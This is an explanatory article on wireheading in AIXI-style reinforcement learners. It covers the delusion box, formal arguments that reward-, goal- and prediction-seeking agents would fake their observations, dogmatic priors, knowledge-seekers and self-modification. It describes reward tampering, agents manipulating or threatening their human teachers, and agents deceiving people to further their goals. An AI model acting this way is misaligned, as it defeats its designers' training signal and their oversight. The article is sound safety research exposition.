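# Wireheading in universal reinforcement learners: the delusion box, AIXI simulations and value reinforcement learning

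## Universal agents, reward and wireheading: the background

In artificial intelligence, wireheading means gaining high reward by taking control of the reward signal, or of whatever produces it, instead of doing the task the reward is meant to encourage. For example, a cleaning robot that earns a point whenever its camera shows a clean floor could tape a photograph of a clean floor over the lens instead of scrubbing. The problem arises in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns by trial and error from a numerical reward. The agent learns what its designers want only through that number, so an agent that controls the number has no further reason to do what they want.

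Most writing about wireheading is informal, but from 2011 on a small group of researchers studied it in settings precise enough for proofs and computer simulations. Their agents are based on AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical model of an ideal reinforcement learner. Some of the work concerns a "delusion box", a device that lets an agent replace its own observations before they reach it. Some of it uses AIXIjs, a program that runs small approximations of AIXI in a web browser. What an agent does in these settings depends on what it maximises, how far ahead it plans and what it believes about the world, all of which the theory behind AIXI defines exactly.

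### The value of an action

In reinforcement learning, an agent and its environment interact in a loop. At each step the agent chooses an action, and the environment, which is everything outside the agent, returns an observation (such as a camera image) and a reward, which is a single number. Rewards can be very sparse. *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Hutter, 2012) gives the example of a chess player who receives +1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 at all other times. The agent's history is the full sequence of actions, observations and rewards so far, and it is the only information the agent has.

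A utility function $u$ assigns a number to each history. *Universal Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Aslanides, Leike and Hutter, 2017), which introduced AIXIjs, lets $u$ be any function of the history. The ordinary reinforcement learner is the special case in which $u$ is the latest reward. The choice of $u$ matters for wireheading because an agent whose utility ignores reward has no obvious reason to tamper with it.

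The agent does not know which environment it faces. It keeps a collection of candidate environments, gives each a weight, and predicts with the weighted average of their predictions. Write $\xi(e \mid h,a)$ for the probability that this average assigns to $e$, the next observation and reward, after history $h$ and action $a$. The value of an action is the expected sum of future utility, provided that the agent makes the best choice at every later step:

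$$Q_m(h,a)=\sum_{e}\xi(e\mid h,a)\,\bigl[u(hae)+V_{m-1}(hae)\bigr]$$

$$V_m(h)=\max_a Q_m(h,a),\qquad V_0(h)=0$$

Here $m$ is the planning horizon, the number of future steps the agent considers, and $Q_m(h,a)$ is the value of taking action $a$ after history $h$ with that horizon. The sum runs over everything the environment might return. The string $hae$ is the history extended by the action and the environment's response, and $u(hae)$ is the utility gained at this step. $V_{m-1}(hae)$ is the value of the best continuation with one fewer step to plan. The agent takes the action with the highest $Q_m$. Some versions also discount future utility; Aslanides and colleagues use a factor of 0.99 per step.

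The agent learns by Bayes' rule. After each step, it multiplies the weight of each candidate environment by the probability that environment had given to what happened, then rescales the weights so that they sum to one. The look-ahead in the formula applies the same updates to imagined futures, so the agent takes into account what it would know at each future step.

### AIXI

AIXI fixes the two things that the formula leaves open. Its utility is the latest reward, and its candidate environments are all the programs $q$ that a universal Turing machine (an idealised computer that can run any program) can execute. Each program reads the agent's actions and prints observations and rewards. Before any experience, program $q$ has weight $2^{-\ell(q)}$, where $\ell(q)$ is its length in bits, so each extra bit halves the weight. AIXI discards a program as soon as it prints an observation or reward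 that differs from what the agent received. Hutter credits Epicurus with the rule of keeping every hypothesis that fits the evidence and Ockham with the preference for simple ones.

Two programs are enough to show the calculation. Suppose program A is 2 bits long and program B is 3 bits long. Their raw weights are 1/4 and 1/8, or 2/3 and 1/3 after rescaling. Real programs would be far longer, but only the difference in length affects the rescaled weights. The agent can go left or right and sees only its reward. The two programs give the following rewards at every step.

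| Action | Reward under A | Reward under B |
|---|---|---|
| Left | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Right | 0 | 1 |

With a horizon of one step, the agent goes left, because 0.4 is more than the 1/3 it expects from going right. With a horizon of two steps, it goes right. If it went left first, it would earn 0.4 and learn nothing, since both programs predict the same reward. Its best second move would be left again, for a total of 0.8. If it goes right first, then with probability 2/3 it earns 0, discovers that A is true, and goes left for 0.4. With probability 1/3 it earns 1, discovers that B is true, and goes right again for another 1. The expected total is 2/3 × 0.4 + 1/3 × 2, or about 0.93. The agent explores without being told to, because trying the unknown action first gives a higher expected reward over two steps.

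Now suppose that, in program B, going right gives a reward of 1 by short-circuiting the wire that carries the reward. Every figure above stays the same, because AIXI's utility is the number it receives, and the calculation does not depend on where that number came from.

AIXI cannot stay ignorant for long about the consequences of the actions it takes. *A Monte-Carlo AIXI Approximation* (Veness, Ng and colleagues, 2009) adapts a proof of Hutter's to bound the total error of AIXI's predictions. The expected squared errors, summed over the agent's whole life, never exceed $K \ln 2$, where $K$ is roughly the length in bits of the shortest program for the true environment. If that program has 1,000 bits, the total stays below 694 however long the agent lives. But the bound covers only the actions AIXI takes, and it may never touch the wire. Aslanides and colleagues point out that AIXI explores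 too little to guarantee the best behaviour in the long run, and that a bad choice of initial weights can make it perform poorly forever. The claim that AIXI would wirehead therefore assumes that it gives substantial weight to environments in which tampering increases reward.

### Monte Carlo AIXI

No computer can run AIXI, because weighting its candidate environments requires knowing which programs reproduce the history so far. No general procedure can tell whether a program that has printed nothing yet is about to print the right answer or is stuck in an endless loop. A computer can approach the true weights by running more programs for longer, but it cannot determine how close it is. Veness and colleagues therefore treat AIXI as a standard of optimal behaviour rather than an algorithm. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report co-written by Hutter,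 still describes the algorithms that provably approach AIXI as impractical. It also notes that AIXI's candidate environments are all computable and AIXI is not, so none of them contains AIXI, and AIXI cannot represent itself as a physical object in the world it models. A real agent is a physical object in its world, and its reward signal travels through that object.

Even when the environment is known, exact planning soon becomes infeasible because the number of possible futures multiplies with every step. The gridworlds of Aslanides and colleagues have five actions, sixteen possible observations and three basic rewards. By a naive count, that makes 240 combinations per step and about 190 trillion futures over six steps.

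Monte Carlo AIXI, designed by Veness and colleagues, deals with both obstacles by approximation. For learning, it replaces the set of all programs with a restricted set of models, which differs between implementations. In one version that Aslanides and colleagues use, the agent knows the layout of a 10 × 10 grid but not which tile holds the reward dispenser, so the set contains 100 models, one for each tile.

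For planning, it samples. The method is a form of Monte Carlo tree search, a technique that earned its reputation in computer Go. The planner plays out one imagined future at a time: it tries an action, draws the environment's answer from the weighted average of the models, updates the weights as if that answer had come, and continues to the horizon. A tree in memory records how often each imagined history has come up and how much reward followed on average. At each point inside the tree the planner tries the action $a$ with the highest score:

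$$\frac{\hat V(ha)}{m(\beta-\alpha)}+C\sqrt{\frac{\log T(h)}{T(ha)}}$$

$\hat V(ha)$ is the average total reward found so far after taking $a$. Dividing it by $m(\beta-\alpha)$, the horizon times the gap between the highest and lowest possible reward, puts it on a common scale. $T$ counts visits, and $C$ is a constant, usually $\sqrt2$. The first term favours actions with a high average reward, and the second favours actions that the planner has rarely tried. When the samples run out, the agent takes the action with the highest estimated value. The estimates converge to the true values as the number of samples grows.

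Planning budgets are small in practice. Aslanides and colleagues mostly used 600 samples and a horizon of six steps, and they concede that such horizons produce short-sighted agents whose behaviour is often poor and highly random. This makes it easier to interpret a simulation in which an agent wireheads than one in which it doesn't. If an agent goes to a tampering device and stays there, it estimates that tampering yields more reward. If it walks past, it may have no incentive to use the device, or the device may be beyond its planning horizon. Its models may also not include such a device, in which case it cannot plan to use one.

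### Wireheading and reward hacking

The word "wireheading" goes back to experiments that James Olds and Peter Milner reported in 1954, in which rats with electrodes in the reward centres of their brains stimulated themselves compulsively.

People often use "wireheading" interchangeably with "reward hacking", which is a wider term. Africa and Ting (2026), in *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, treat wireheading as the kind of reward hacking in which the agent interferes with how the reward is computed or observed. In the more familiar kind, the reward function correctly measures what its designers specified, but they chose the wrong thing to measure. For example, a game-playing agent may find a bug that inflates its score, which is a real score but a poor stand-in for playing well. This problem calls for a better specification of the reward, while wireheading calls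 for a design in which the agent cannot get control of its reward signal.

The line between reward hacking and tampering with the measurement is less clear than this suggests. Africa and Ting's examples of reward hacking include a robotic gripper that learned to place itself between a camera and an object, so that it appeared to hold the object. By their own definition, this could equally be called tampering with the measurement, since the gripper changed the view of whoever judged the result. The work on universal agents mostly avoids such disputes because its environments explicitly include the opportunity to tamper.

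### Warnings before 2011

People suspected that AIXI had a problem of this sort before there was formal work on it, and much of the early discussion took place on mailing lists. In 2004 a contributor to one list complained that the Gödel machine, Jürgen Schmidhuber's design for a program that rewrites itself, had inherited a weakness from AIXI, in that someone could define its utility function carelessly. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of advanced AI, replied in the same thread, *A difficulty with AI reflectivity*, that this was, in short, the entire problem of "Friendly AI" (his name for AI that is safe and beneficial). In 2005 he argued specifically that AIXI would find ways to seize its reward channel, and so would not do what its users were trying to train it to do through that channel.

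A year later Yudkowsky was arguing with Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist who had proposed in 2001 that superintelligent machines should take expressions of human happiness as their values. In a June 2006 message headed *Two draft papers*, Yudkowsky told him that he would have liked to use AIXI as a mathematically clear example of a similar failure. Hibbard eventually accepted a version of the criticism, conceding in *The Error in My 2001 VisFiles Column* that his machine would maximise its reinforcement by modifying people to make them easier to satisfy. He called this an instance of a general problem with reinforcement learning that Hutter had described in 2005.

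Hutter had described wireheading in his book *Universal Artificial Intelligence*, but he drew a milder conclusion. He wrote that a sufficiently intelligent agent might manipulate or threaten its human teachers to get more reward. With no human to manipulate, AIXI might hack into its reward feedback directly. He expected AIXI to avoid hacking its reward, because doing so was unlikely to help it survive, much as most people avoid hard drugs for fear of the long-term consequences.

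Whether this argument holds depends on the numbers. Suppose an agent with ten steps left can get a reward of 0.4 per step by doing its task, or 1 per step by tampering until the tampering destroys it. Doing the task for all ten steps yields 4. If the agent would survive three steps of tampering, tampering yields 3, so it does the task. If it would survive five, tampering yields 5, so it tampers. The agent does its task only when tampering is soon fatal in its environment. An agent clever enough to secure its power supply first would remove that protection, and AIXI is by definition good at finding such plans.

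In *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), Steve Omohundro discussed wireheading as a problem of counterfeit utility. His example was Eurisko, a program by Douglas Lenat that scored its own rules. One rule rose to the top by adding its name to the list of those responsible for other rules' successes. Omohundro expected a rational system to guard against such counterfeits, since a false signal does nothing for its current goals. This argument is persuasive for a system whose goals concern the outside world, but it doesn't apply to AIXI, whose goal is the reward signal itself. In a later literature survey, Yampolskiy (2013) reported that many people believed rational machines would choose not to wirehead, but he judged the problem unsolved.

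None of these writers offered a theorem or an experiment. In 2012 Hutter listed the social questions that an AIXI robot would raise, including whether it would take drugs by hacking its reward system. He answered "Likely no", because it would die and its long-term reward would be small. He also cited a 2011 paper in which Mark Ring and Laurent Orseau had reached a different answer.

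## The 2011 delusion box: which of four agents would use it

The agents in the first half of Ring and Orseau's *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011) cannot die, which removes the danger on which Hutter's answer depended. Ring and Orseau gave four such agents access to a device that changes observations before they reach the agent. They argued that three would use it to cheat: one that maximises reward, one that tries to achieve a goal and one that tries to predict correctly. They expected the fourth, which maximises its knowledge of the world, to leave the device alone.

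### How the box works

The usual model of reinforcement learning places the agent outside its environment, so the agent receives exactly what the environment sends. Ring and Orseau considered this unrealistic. An agent in the real world controls some of what surrounds it, and that includes whatever sits in front of its sensors. They therefore split the environment into two parts. The inner environment is the ordinary world, which contains the task. The delusion box stands between the inner environment and the agent, and every observation passes through it. Each step runs as follows:

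1. The agent sends an action with two parts, $a=\langle d,a^e\rangle$. The part $a^e$ is an ordinary action, such as moving an arm, and $d$ is a program for the box to run.
2. The inner environment receives $a^e$ and returns an observation $o^e$. It cannot read $d$.
3. The box runs $d$ on $o^e$.
4. The agent receives the result, $o=d(o^e)$.

The box starts with a program that returns every observation unchanged, so the agent sees the world as it is. After that, the agent can send the box any program. Take a cleaning robot whose observation consists of a camera image and a reward, which is 1 for a clean floor and 0 for a dirty one. A program that returns the image unchanged and sets the reward to 1 gives the robot a perfect score even when the floor is dirty. A program that ignores the input and returns a stored picture of a clean floor has the same effect as taping a photograph over the lens.

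The agent does not know at first that its actions have two parts. It has a list of possible actions and can learn only from experience that some of them change what it sees.

Ring and Orseau meant the box to stand for any shortcut of this kind, such as reprogramming the hardware that delivers the reward. Hibbard (2013), in *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, noted that the box precisely matches the original rat experiments only for an agent with a reward signal, which corresponds to the current in the rat's brain. The other three agents have no such signal, so calling their use of the box wireheading is an extrapolation, though he thought it a natural one.

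### Four agents with one planning rule

All four agents choose actions by the same rule, a slightly more general form of the value formula for AIXI:

$$v_t(h)=w(t,|h|)\,u(h)+\max_{a}\sum_{o}\rho(o\mid ha)\,v_t(hao)$$

Here $v_t(h)$ is the value of a possible future history $h$ of length $|h|$ to an agent planning at time $t$. The candidate environments are programs, and $\rho(h)$ is the total initial weight of the programs that would produce $h$. These weights determine $\rho(o\mid ha)$, the probability of an observation $o$ after history $h$ and action $a$. The new term is the horizon function $w(t,k)$, the weight that an agent planning at time $t$ gives to utility at step $k$. The four agents differ only in $u$ and $w$.

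| Agent | Utility $u(h)$ | Horizon function |
|---|---|---|
| Reward-seeking | The latest reward, between 0 and 1 | The next $m$ steps count equally |
| Goal-seeking | 1 at the step that achieves the goal, otherwise 0 | Each further step counts half as much |
| Prediction-seeking | 1 if the agent predicted the latest observation, otherwise 0 | The next $m$ steps count equally |
| Knowledge-seeking | $-\rho(h)$ | Only the point $m$ steps ahead counts |

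AIXI is the reward-seeking agent with weights set by program length. The goal-seeking agent can achieve its goal at most once, and the goal depends only on its observations. Its goal can therefore be that the camera shows a finished bridge, but not that a finished bridge exists. The prediction-seeking agent always guesses the observation with the highest probability under $\rho$.

The knowledge-seeking agent's utility is $-\rho(h)$, where $\rho(h)$ is the total weight of the candidate programs consistent with the history $h$. Observations that rule out programs lower $\rho(h)$, so the agent maximises its utility by ruling out as much of that weight as possible.

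Each agent also has an informed counterpart, which knows the true environment and uses that knowledge instead of $\rho$ to predict the results of its actions. Ring and Orseau consider a learner's behavior optimal if it takes the same actions as its informed counterpart.

### Statement 1: the reward agent uses the box

Ring and Orseau first claim that the reward-seeking agent will use the box. Let $P(DB)$ be the probability the agent assigns to a delusion box existing, and let $\bar r$ be the reward per step it expects if a box exists but the agent doesn't use it. They compare two values, which are easiest to read as averages per step.

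If the box exists, an agent that tries to use it can program a reward of 1 at every step. If there is no box, the attempt might earn nothing. The value of trying is therefore more than $P(DB)\cdot 1$.

If the agent does not try, it gets $\bar r$ where there is a box. Where there is none, it might at best get 1. The value of abstaining is therefore less than $P(DB)\,\bar r+(1-P(DB))\cdot 1$. The agent certainly uses the box once the low estimate for trying exceeds the high estimate for abstaining:

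$$P(DB) > P(DB)\,\bar r + 1 - P(DB)$$

Collecting the terms in $P(DB)$ gives $P(DB)\,(2-\bar r)>1$, so the condition is

$$P(DB) > \frac{1}{2-\bar r}$$

| Average reward without the box, $\bar r$ | Threshold for $P(DB)$ |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | 0.67 |
| 0.9 | 0.91 |

For instance, an agent with an honest reward of $\bar r=0.5$ that is 70% sure the box works expects more than 0.7 from trying it and less than 0.35 + 0.3 = 0.65 from abstaining. An agent with a higher honest reward has to be more confident in the box before trying it, because cheating adds less, and at $\bar r = 1$ it adds nothing.

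The threshold is an upper limit because the derivation assumes the worst case for cheating, in which trying without a box earns nothing and abstaining without a box earns the maximum. If a failed attempt instead does no harm, and the agent earns $\bar r < 1$ by abstaining whether or not there is a box, then trying is worth $P(DB)+(1-P(DB))\,\bar r$. This exceeds $\bar r$ for any positive $P(DB)$, so the agent tries the box even if it thinks a box is very unlikely to exist.

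Hibbard (2012) pointed out in *Model-based Utility Functions* that the argument works for any $\rho$, however AIXI weights its candidates, and also for an agent that predicts with a single best model instead of a weighted mixture. Ring and Orseau add in a footnote that the Gödel machine, Schmidhuber's self-rewriting program, would not prevent an agent from using the box.

The informed reward agent knows that the box is there, so $P(DB)$ is 1 and the comparison is between 1 and $\bar r$. This proves Statement 1 for that agent, provided that honest work earns less than the maximum reward. Statement 1 is in doubt only for agents that have to discover the box themselves.

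### Statement 2: the goal-seeker takes the shortest route

The goal-seeking agent halves the value of its goal for every step of delay, so it will use the box whenever faking the goal is sufficiently faster than achieving it. Let $|o^+|$ be the length of the shortest string of observations that would satisfy the goal, and let $l$ be the number of actions needed to achieve the goal without the box. Each action yields only one observation, so $l$ is at least $|o^+|$.

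If there is a box, the agent can program it to produce the shortest satisfying string, so the value of trying is more than $P(DB)\cdot 2^{-|o^+|}$. The value of working honestly is less than $2^{-l}$, with or without a box. The agent therefore uses the box no later than when

$$P(DB) > 2^{\,|o^+|-l}$$

Suppose a robot must build a bridge, and its goal counts as achieved when a single camera image shows the bridge complete, so $|o^+|=1$. If honest building takes ten actions, the threshold is $2^{1-10}$, or 1/512, so the robot will try to fake the image even if it thinks it has only a 0.2% chance of succeeding. If the goal were three green lights in a row and took five actions to achieve honestly, the threshold would be 1/4. When faking and working take equally long, the threshold is 1 and the argument gives no reason to cheat.

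The goal-seeker's threshold can be far below the reward agent's, which the paper's bound puts at one half or more. This comes from the steep discounting as much as from the goal. An agent that halves the value of a bridge with every step prefers a small chance of a bridge now to a guaranteed bridge much later, and for the same reason it would take reckless shortcuts that don't involve the delusion box.

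The goal-seeker can achieve its goal only once, so nothing that happens afterwards has any utility. It uses the box for as long as it takes to fake the goal, which is one step in the bridge example. After that, all its actions have the same value, and it picks among them by the fixed order Ring and Orseau use to break ties.

### Statement 3: the prediction-seeker makes its world predictable

The argument for the prediction-seeking agent relies on the fact that a predictor makes roughly $-\log_2\rho(q)$ errors before it predicts perfectly, where $\rho(q)$ is the weight it initially gives the true environment $q$. When there are two possible observations per step, for example, the predictor always chooses the one with more weight behind it, so each error eliminates at least half of the remaining weight but never the true environment.

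The set of all environments that contain a delusion box has more weight than any of its members, including the true environment. The agent therefore needs fewer errors to become convinced that a box exists than to learn which environment it is in. If the true environment has weight $2^{-100}$ and the whole set has weight $2^{-10}$, the agent needs about 100 errors to learn its environment but only about 10 to become convinced that there is a box. After those first 10 or so, it can program the box to print zeros forever, predict zero correctly at every step, and avoid the other 90 errors.

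The prediction-seeking agent needs a long enough horizon to make trying the delusion box worthwhile. Ring and Orseau say it will try the box immediately once environments with a box make up more than half of the remaining weight. But an agent that is 55% sure of the box, and already predicts the real world correctly nine times out of ten, may lose accuracy on its next prediction by trying. One attempt usually settles whether the box exists and causes perhaps one error, and success brings perfect predictions for the rest of the horizon. With a horizon of a hundred steps, the attempt is clearly worth it.

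The example also shows that the goal of predicting well is a poor substitute for the goal of understanding the world. The agent's utility counts correct guesses, and the easiest way to guess correctly is to make what happens next easy to predict.

### Which agents have to blind themselves

The three agents that would use the delusion box lose different amounts of information by doing so. A reward agent's utility depends only on the reward part of its observation, so the box's program can set the reward to 1 and leave the rest of the observation unchanged. The cleaning robot, for example, can receive the maximum reward and still see the dirt.

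The goal-seeker cannot generally do this, because its goal is a function of its observations and it has to replace them to fake the goal. While the bridge-building robot looks at a false picture of a bridge, it does not see the river. The prediction-seeker also has to replace its observations, because any real observation of a complicated world might cause a prediction error.

Ring and Orseau compare the reward agent to a human drug user, except that the agent can still reason and receive information. They think the goal-seeker and the prediction-seeker resemble human users more closely, because they cut themselves off from the world. The *delusion box* entry on LessWrong, a discussion site for rationality and AI, describes the box as a device an agent uses to sabotage its own source of information. That description fits those two agents, but the reward agent only needs to falsify one number,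 its reward.

The reward agent, however, has no reason to keep watching the inner environment. If the agent cannot die, every program that sets the reward to 1 has the same value to it, whether the program passes on the camera image or a blank screen, and a fixed tie-breaking order decides which one it uses. Information from the inner environment is useful to a cheating agent only if something there can interfere with the cheating, for example by altering the agent's code.

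### Statement 4: the knowledge-seeker looks at the world

In *Laurent Orseau on Artificial General Intelligence*, a 2013 interview with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), Orseau said he expected the knowledge-seeker to be different because an agent can fake rewards by manipulating its environment but cannot fake knowledge. If the agent programs the box to ignore the world and print zeros, every environment with a box would print zeros, so the observation rules out none of them. However long the agent continues, $\rho(h)$ cannot fall below the total weight of all environments with a box. If the agent observes the inner environment instead, it can rule out the boxed environments that differ from the real one. $\rho(h)$ can then fall towards the weight of the true environment alone, and a lower $\rho(h)$ means higher utility.

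A small example shows the calculation and why Ring and Orseau claim only that the agent "will not consistently use" the box. Suppose there are four candidate worlds, each with weight 1/4. Two contain a box and two do not. In each pair, one inner environment always shows 0 and the other always shows 1. At each step the agent either watches, leaving the observation alone, or fakes, telling the box to show 2. Without a box, faking has no effect. The true world has a box and an inner environment that shows 1, and the agent measures its knowledge two steps from now.

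| Plan | Worlds still possible | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| Fake twice | Both worlds with a box | −1/2 |
| Watch twice | Both worlds that show 1 | −1/2 |
| Fake once, watch once | Only the true world | −1/4 |

The agent's best plan is to use the box once, because seeing a 2 proves that the box exists. After that, the agent can learn nothing more from the box and gains only by watching the world without it.

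Some programs for the box preserve information. If the agent programmed the box to swap 0 and 1, it could still tell the inner environments apart, and its utility would be the same as if it had observed them unaltered. The argument applies only to programs that hide differences between possible worlds, which are the ones that matter for self-deception.

Ring and Orseau argue for Statement 4 only for the informed agent. This agent already knows which world it is in, and its utility is the amount that its observations would teach someone who did not. They expect the learner to behave similarly, and all four learners to approach their informed counterparts over time, "as for AIXI". This expectation was already doubtful for AIXI, because Orseau (2010) had proved in *Optimality Issues of Universal Greedy Agents with Static Priors* that AIXI can behave suboptimally, and had extended the result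 to any fixed choice of initial weights.

The knowledge-seeker has better support. Orseau's *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents* (2011) proves that such an agent becomes optimal in the long run for a certain class of horizon functions. An agent rewarded for learning has a reason to try actions whose effects it does not know, and AIXI can lack this reason.

The small example shows why the restriction to some horizon functions matters. The agent there counts only the knowledge it will have two steps from now, a point that moves forward with each step. Once it has faked and only needs to watch, watching now and watching at the next step lead to the same knowledge at the horizon, so the two plans tie. If the fixed order for breaking ties puts faking first, the agent fakes now and plans to watch later. It faces the same tie at every later step, so it never watches. This problem disappears if the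 agent can always learn more from the inner environment than it has time to learn before its horizon, because then every wasted step reduces what it will know at the horizon. A rich world probably satisfies this condition, but without it Statement 4 does not follow from the agent's definition.

### Would a learning agent ever believe in the box?

Ring and Orseau wrote that they offered "statements" and "arguments" instead of theorems and proofs, though they gave proofs where they could. Hibbard also judged that the arguments, despite their formal style, were not complete proofs. For the reward agent, the largest gap is where $P(DB)$ comes from. Ring and Orseau assume in a footnote that the agent has already explored its environment and that its estimate of $P(DB)$ is as high as the argument needs.

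If the agent experiments at all, this is a reasonable assumption. Suppose that environments with a box start with a total weight of 0.01, and that the agent tries an action that programs a reward of 1. Suppose also that this action always produces a reward of 1 if there is a box, but only one time in ten if there isn't. After one success, Bayes' rule raises $P(DB)$ from 0.01 to 0.09. After two it is 0.50, and after three it is 0.91, which is just high enough for an agent that can get 0.9 without the box to use the box instead.

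But an agent that acts optimally on its beliefs, as AIXI does, experiments only when it expects the experiment to increase its reward. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, showed that beliefs can rule this out, using a construction that works for any policy a computer can carry out. A policy is a rule that fixes the agent's action after every history. One such policy is "do the task and never reprogram the box".

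The construction adds one environment, $\nu$, to an ordinary mixture $\xi$ of all candidate environments. As long as the agent follows the policy, $\nu$ behaves exactly as $\xi$ predicts. Once the agent departs from the policy, $\nu$ gives a reward of 0 forever, which Leike and Hutter call hell. The new mixture gives $\nu$ and $\xi$ raw weights of 1/2 and $\varepsilon/2$, where $\varepsilon$ is a small number. After rescaling, these weights are $1/(1+\varepsilon)$ and $\varepsilon/(1+\varepsilon)$. The new mixture is just as universal as the old one because every candidate environment, with or without a delusion box, still has some weight.

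With $\varepsilon=0.1$ the weights are 0.91 and 0.09. If the agent reprograms the box, it expects an average reward of at most 0.09, since its reward would be 0 under $\nu$ and at most 1 under $\xi$. If it expects an average reward above 0.1 from the policy, it keeps following the policy. Following the policy never changes the weights, because $\nu$ and $\xi$ make the same predictions about everything that happens on the way. $P(DB)$ therefore never rises above 0.09, while the threshold in Statement 1 is at least 0.5. The agent may never use the box, even if the box works.

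Leike and Hutter call this a dogmatic prior. They prove that, for agents with a fixed lifetime, any policy is the only optimal one under some universal prior. The choice of prior can therefore make AIXI avoid the box entirely or use it at every step.

These priors are contrived, and the theorem does not make it likely that AIXI would abstain. But it does show that AIXI's definition alone does not imply that AIXI will use the delusion box. The definition leaves open which universal Turing machine sets the weights, and Leike and Hutter saw no agreed way to choose one. The defensible version of Statement 1 is that a reward agent will use the box if it gives the box enough probability.

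The condition is easier to meet for agents that people might really build. Designers usually want an agent to explore more than AIXI does, and Leike and Hutter suggest adding an exploration component as a remedy for bad priors. Aslanides's *AIXIjs*, the documentation for the browser program, describes an agent that explores for a while whenever it expects to gain more than a set amount of information. Because it explores more, such an agent is less likely to be stuck with false beliefs about the world and more likely to find the box.

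### A box that can produce noise

In *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, Hibbard (2015) identified a weakness in the argument for the knowledge-seeker. He allowed that a knowledge-seeker may prefer the real world to the box, but only if the agent cannot yet predict the environment and the programs it sends to the box cannot generate all observations at random with equal probability.

Suppose the box contains a sixteen-sided die, with one face for each possible observation. The candidate environments in Ring and Orseau's setting are programs that always give the same output for the same actions, so no single program represents a random die. Instead, many programs each contain a different fixed sequence of rolls. When the die shows 7, the agent rules out every program with a different number at that point in its sequence, which leaves about one sixteenth of the previous weight. This agent therefore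 counts even a random roll as information about which program is its environment.

After ten rolls, $\rho(h)$ is smaller by a factor of about a trillion. An inner environment only as surprising as a coin toss at each step would reduce it by a factor of 1,024 in the same time. The agent prefers the die and will go on preferring it, because it can keep rolling forever. The limit on how far $\rho(h)$ can fall kept the agent away from a box full of zeros, but there is no such limit for a box full of noise, so the agent would keep using the box for noise rather than for a perfect score.

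Strictly, this does not refute Statement 4. Ring and Orseau defined the program $d$ as a function, which returns the same output whenever it receives the same input, so their box has no source of randomness. But a real delusion box would not have this restriction. Random number generators are easy to obtain, and a robot that can put a photograph in front of its camera can also point the camera at the static on an untuned television.

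The better answer is to change what counts as knowledge. Aslanides gives utility functions for three knowledge-seeking agents. The one he calls Square is closest to the 2011 agent. Its utility at each step is minus the probability it had assigned to the latest observation. It scores −1 for an observation it was certain of and −1/2 for a fair coin toss, so it prefers coin tosses. The Kullback–Leibler agent's utility is instead the change in its uncertainty about which environment it is in. If all its candidate environments agree that the coin is fair, a toss halves all their weights, rescaling restores them, and the agent gains nothing.

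Orseau et al., in *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents for Stochastic Environments*, designed a successor to the 2011 knowledge-seeker for candidate environments that can include chance. They proved that it does not treat noise as information and that it learns to predict the consequences of actions it does not take. AIXI lacks this second ability, which a learner would need to understand the box without becoming attached to it. Once the successor has learned how the box works, neither zeros nor random observations can change its beliefs any further. Hibbard's objection about random boxes therefore applies to the 2011 agent but not to its successor. A later browser simulation compares the two kinds of agent next to a source of noise.

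### Is a knowledge-seeker the right agent to build?

Ring and Orseau concluded that the knowledge-seeker may be the best suited of the four to serve as an artificial general intelligence, a system with broad abilities comparable to a human's, because it is interested in every part of its environment. The reward agent, the goal-seeker and the prediction-seeker have no inherent interest in the environment, only in some inner value, and making sure that such a value works as intended could take a great deal of effort in a complicated world.

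The conclusion that the knowledge-seeker is "best suited" depends on Ring and Orseau's standard, which is whether an agent behaves as its design intends. But the knowledge-seeker is designed only to learn. The designers of most systems want something else from them, which the knowledge-seeker's utility does not include. Orseau presented this as an advantage, describing an autonomous agent that needs no teacher and explores its world completely. It also means that nobody can instruct the agent through its reward. A cleaning robot built this way would not fake a clean floor, but it would clean one only if it could learn something by doing so.

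Hibbard made a similar complaint in 2012, calling the knowledge-seeker's utility and horizon functions very specialised. In his 2015 book he added that the agent could still take what he calls unintended instrumental actions, which are harmful steps that help an agent maximise its utility. His examples include deceiving people, controlling other agents and acquiring more sensors. All of these could help an agent to learn, and the knowledge-seeker's utility function does not penalise them. Hibbard wanted a defence against self-delusion that would work for agents whose goals people had chosen, and an agent that can pursue only knowledge does not provide one.

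## The delusion box when the agent's own code can be changed

An agent that cannot die can use the delusion box without risk. Ring and Orseau remove this protection in the second half of their paper by putting the agent's program inside the environment, which can read and rewrite it. They argue that a reward agent with a delusion box then behaves exactly like an agent whose only aim is to keep its code unchanged.

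The setting extends a companion paper, *Self-modification and mortality in artificial agents* (Orseau and Ring, 2011), in which agents could rewrite their own programs and the environment could read but not change them. These agents were mortal because they could turn themselves into programs that no longer pursued their utility. An agent can die in this sense while still running, as a cleaning robot would if a software update left it driving in circles forever.

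### How the program enters the world

In the mortal version of the delusion box, each step runs as follows:

1. An outside computer of unlimited speed runs the agent's current program, which produces an action with three parts, $a=\langle d,a^e,c'\rangle$. As before, $d$ is a program for the box and $a^e$ is an ordinary action. The new part, $c'$, is the program that the agent proposes as its successor.
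2. The inner environment receives $a^e$ and $c'$, and the box applies $d$ to what the inner environment sends back.
3. The agent receives $o=\langle o'',c\rangle$. Here $o''$ is the output of the box, and $c$ is the program that will choose the next action. The environment decides what $c$ is, so it may install $c'$, keep the old program or substitute another.

The initial program, $c_0$, chooses the action with the highest value under this formula:

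$$v_t(h,a)=\sum_{o=\langle o'',c\rangle}\rho(o\mid ha)\,\bigl[w(t,|h'|)\,u(h')+v_t(h',c(h'))\bigr],\qquad h'=hao$$

The formula for immortal agents assumed that the agent would make the best choice at every later step. This one instead uses $c(h')$, the action that the program in place at that point would choose. If an action would lead the environment to install a useless program, the agent expects a useless program to act from then on. The utility function $u$ is still the one in the program doing the planning.

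### The Simpleton Gambit

The companion paper introduced the Simpleton Gambit, a test of whether an agent would modify itself to its own detriment. The gambit offers an agent the highest possible utility at every future step if it becomes a simpleton, a program that takes the same default action forever. Heinisch called it a Faustian deal in *Universal agents and utility functions*.

The value formula implies an answer for each of the four agents, provided that the agent believes the offer.

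| Agent | What the environment must supply | When the agent accepts |
|---|---|---|
| Reward-seeking | A reward of 1 at every step | Whenever it expects less than 1 otherwise |
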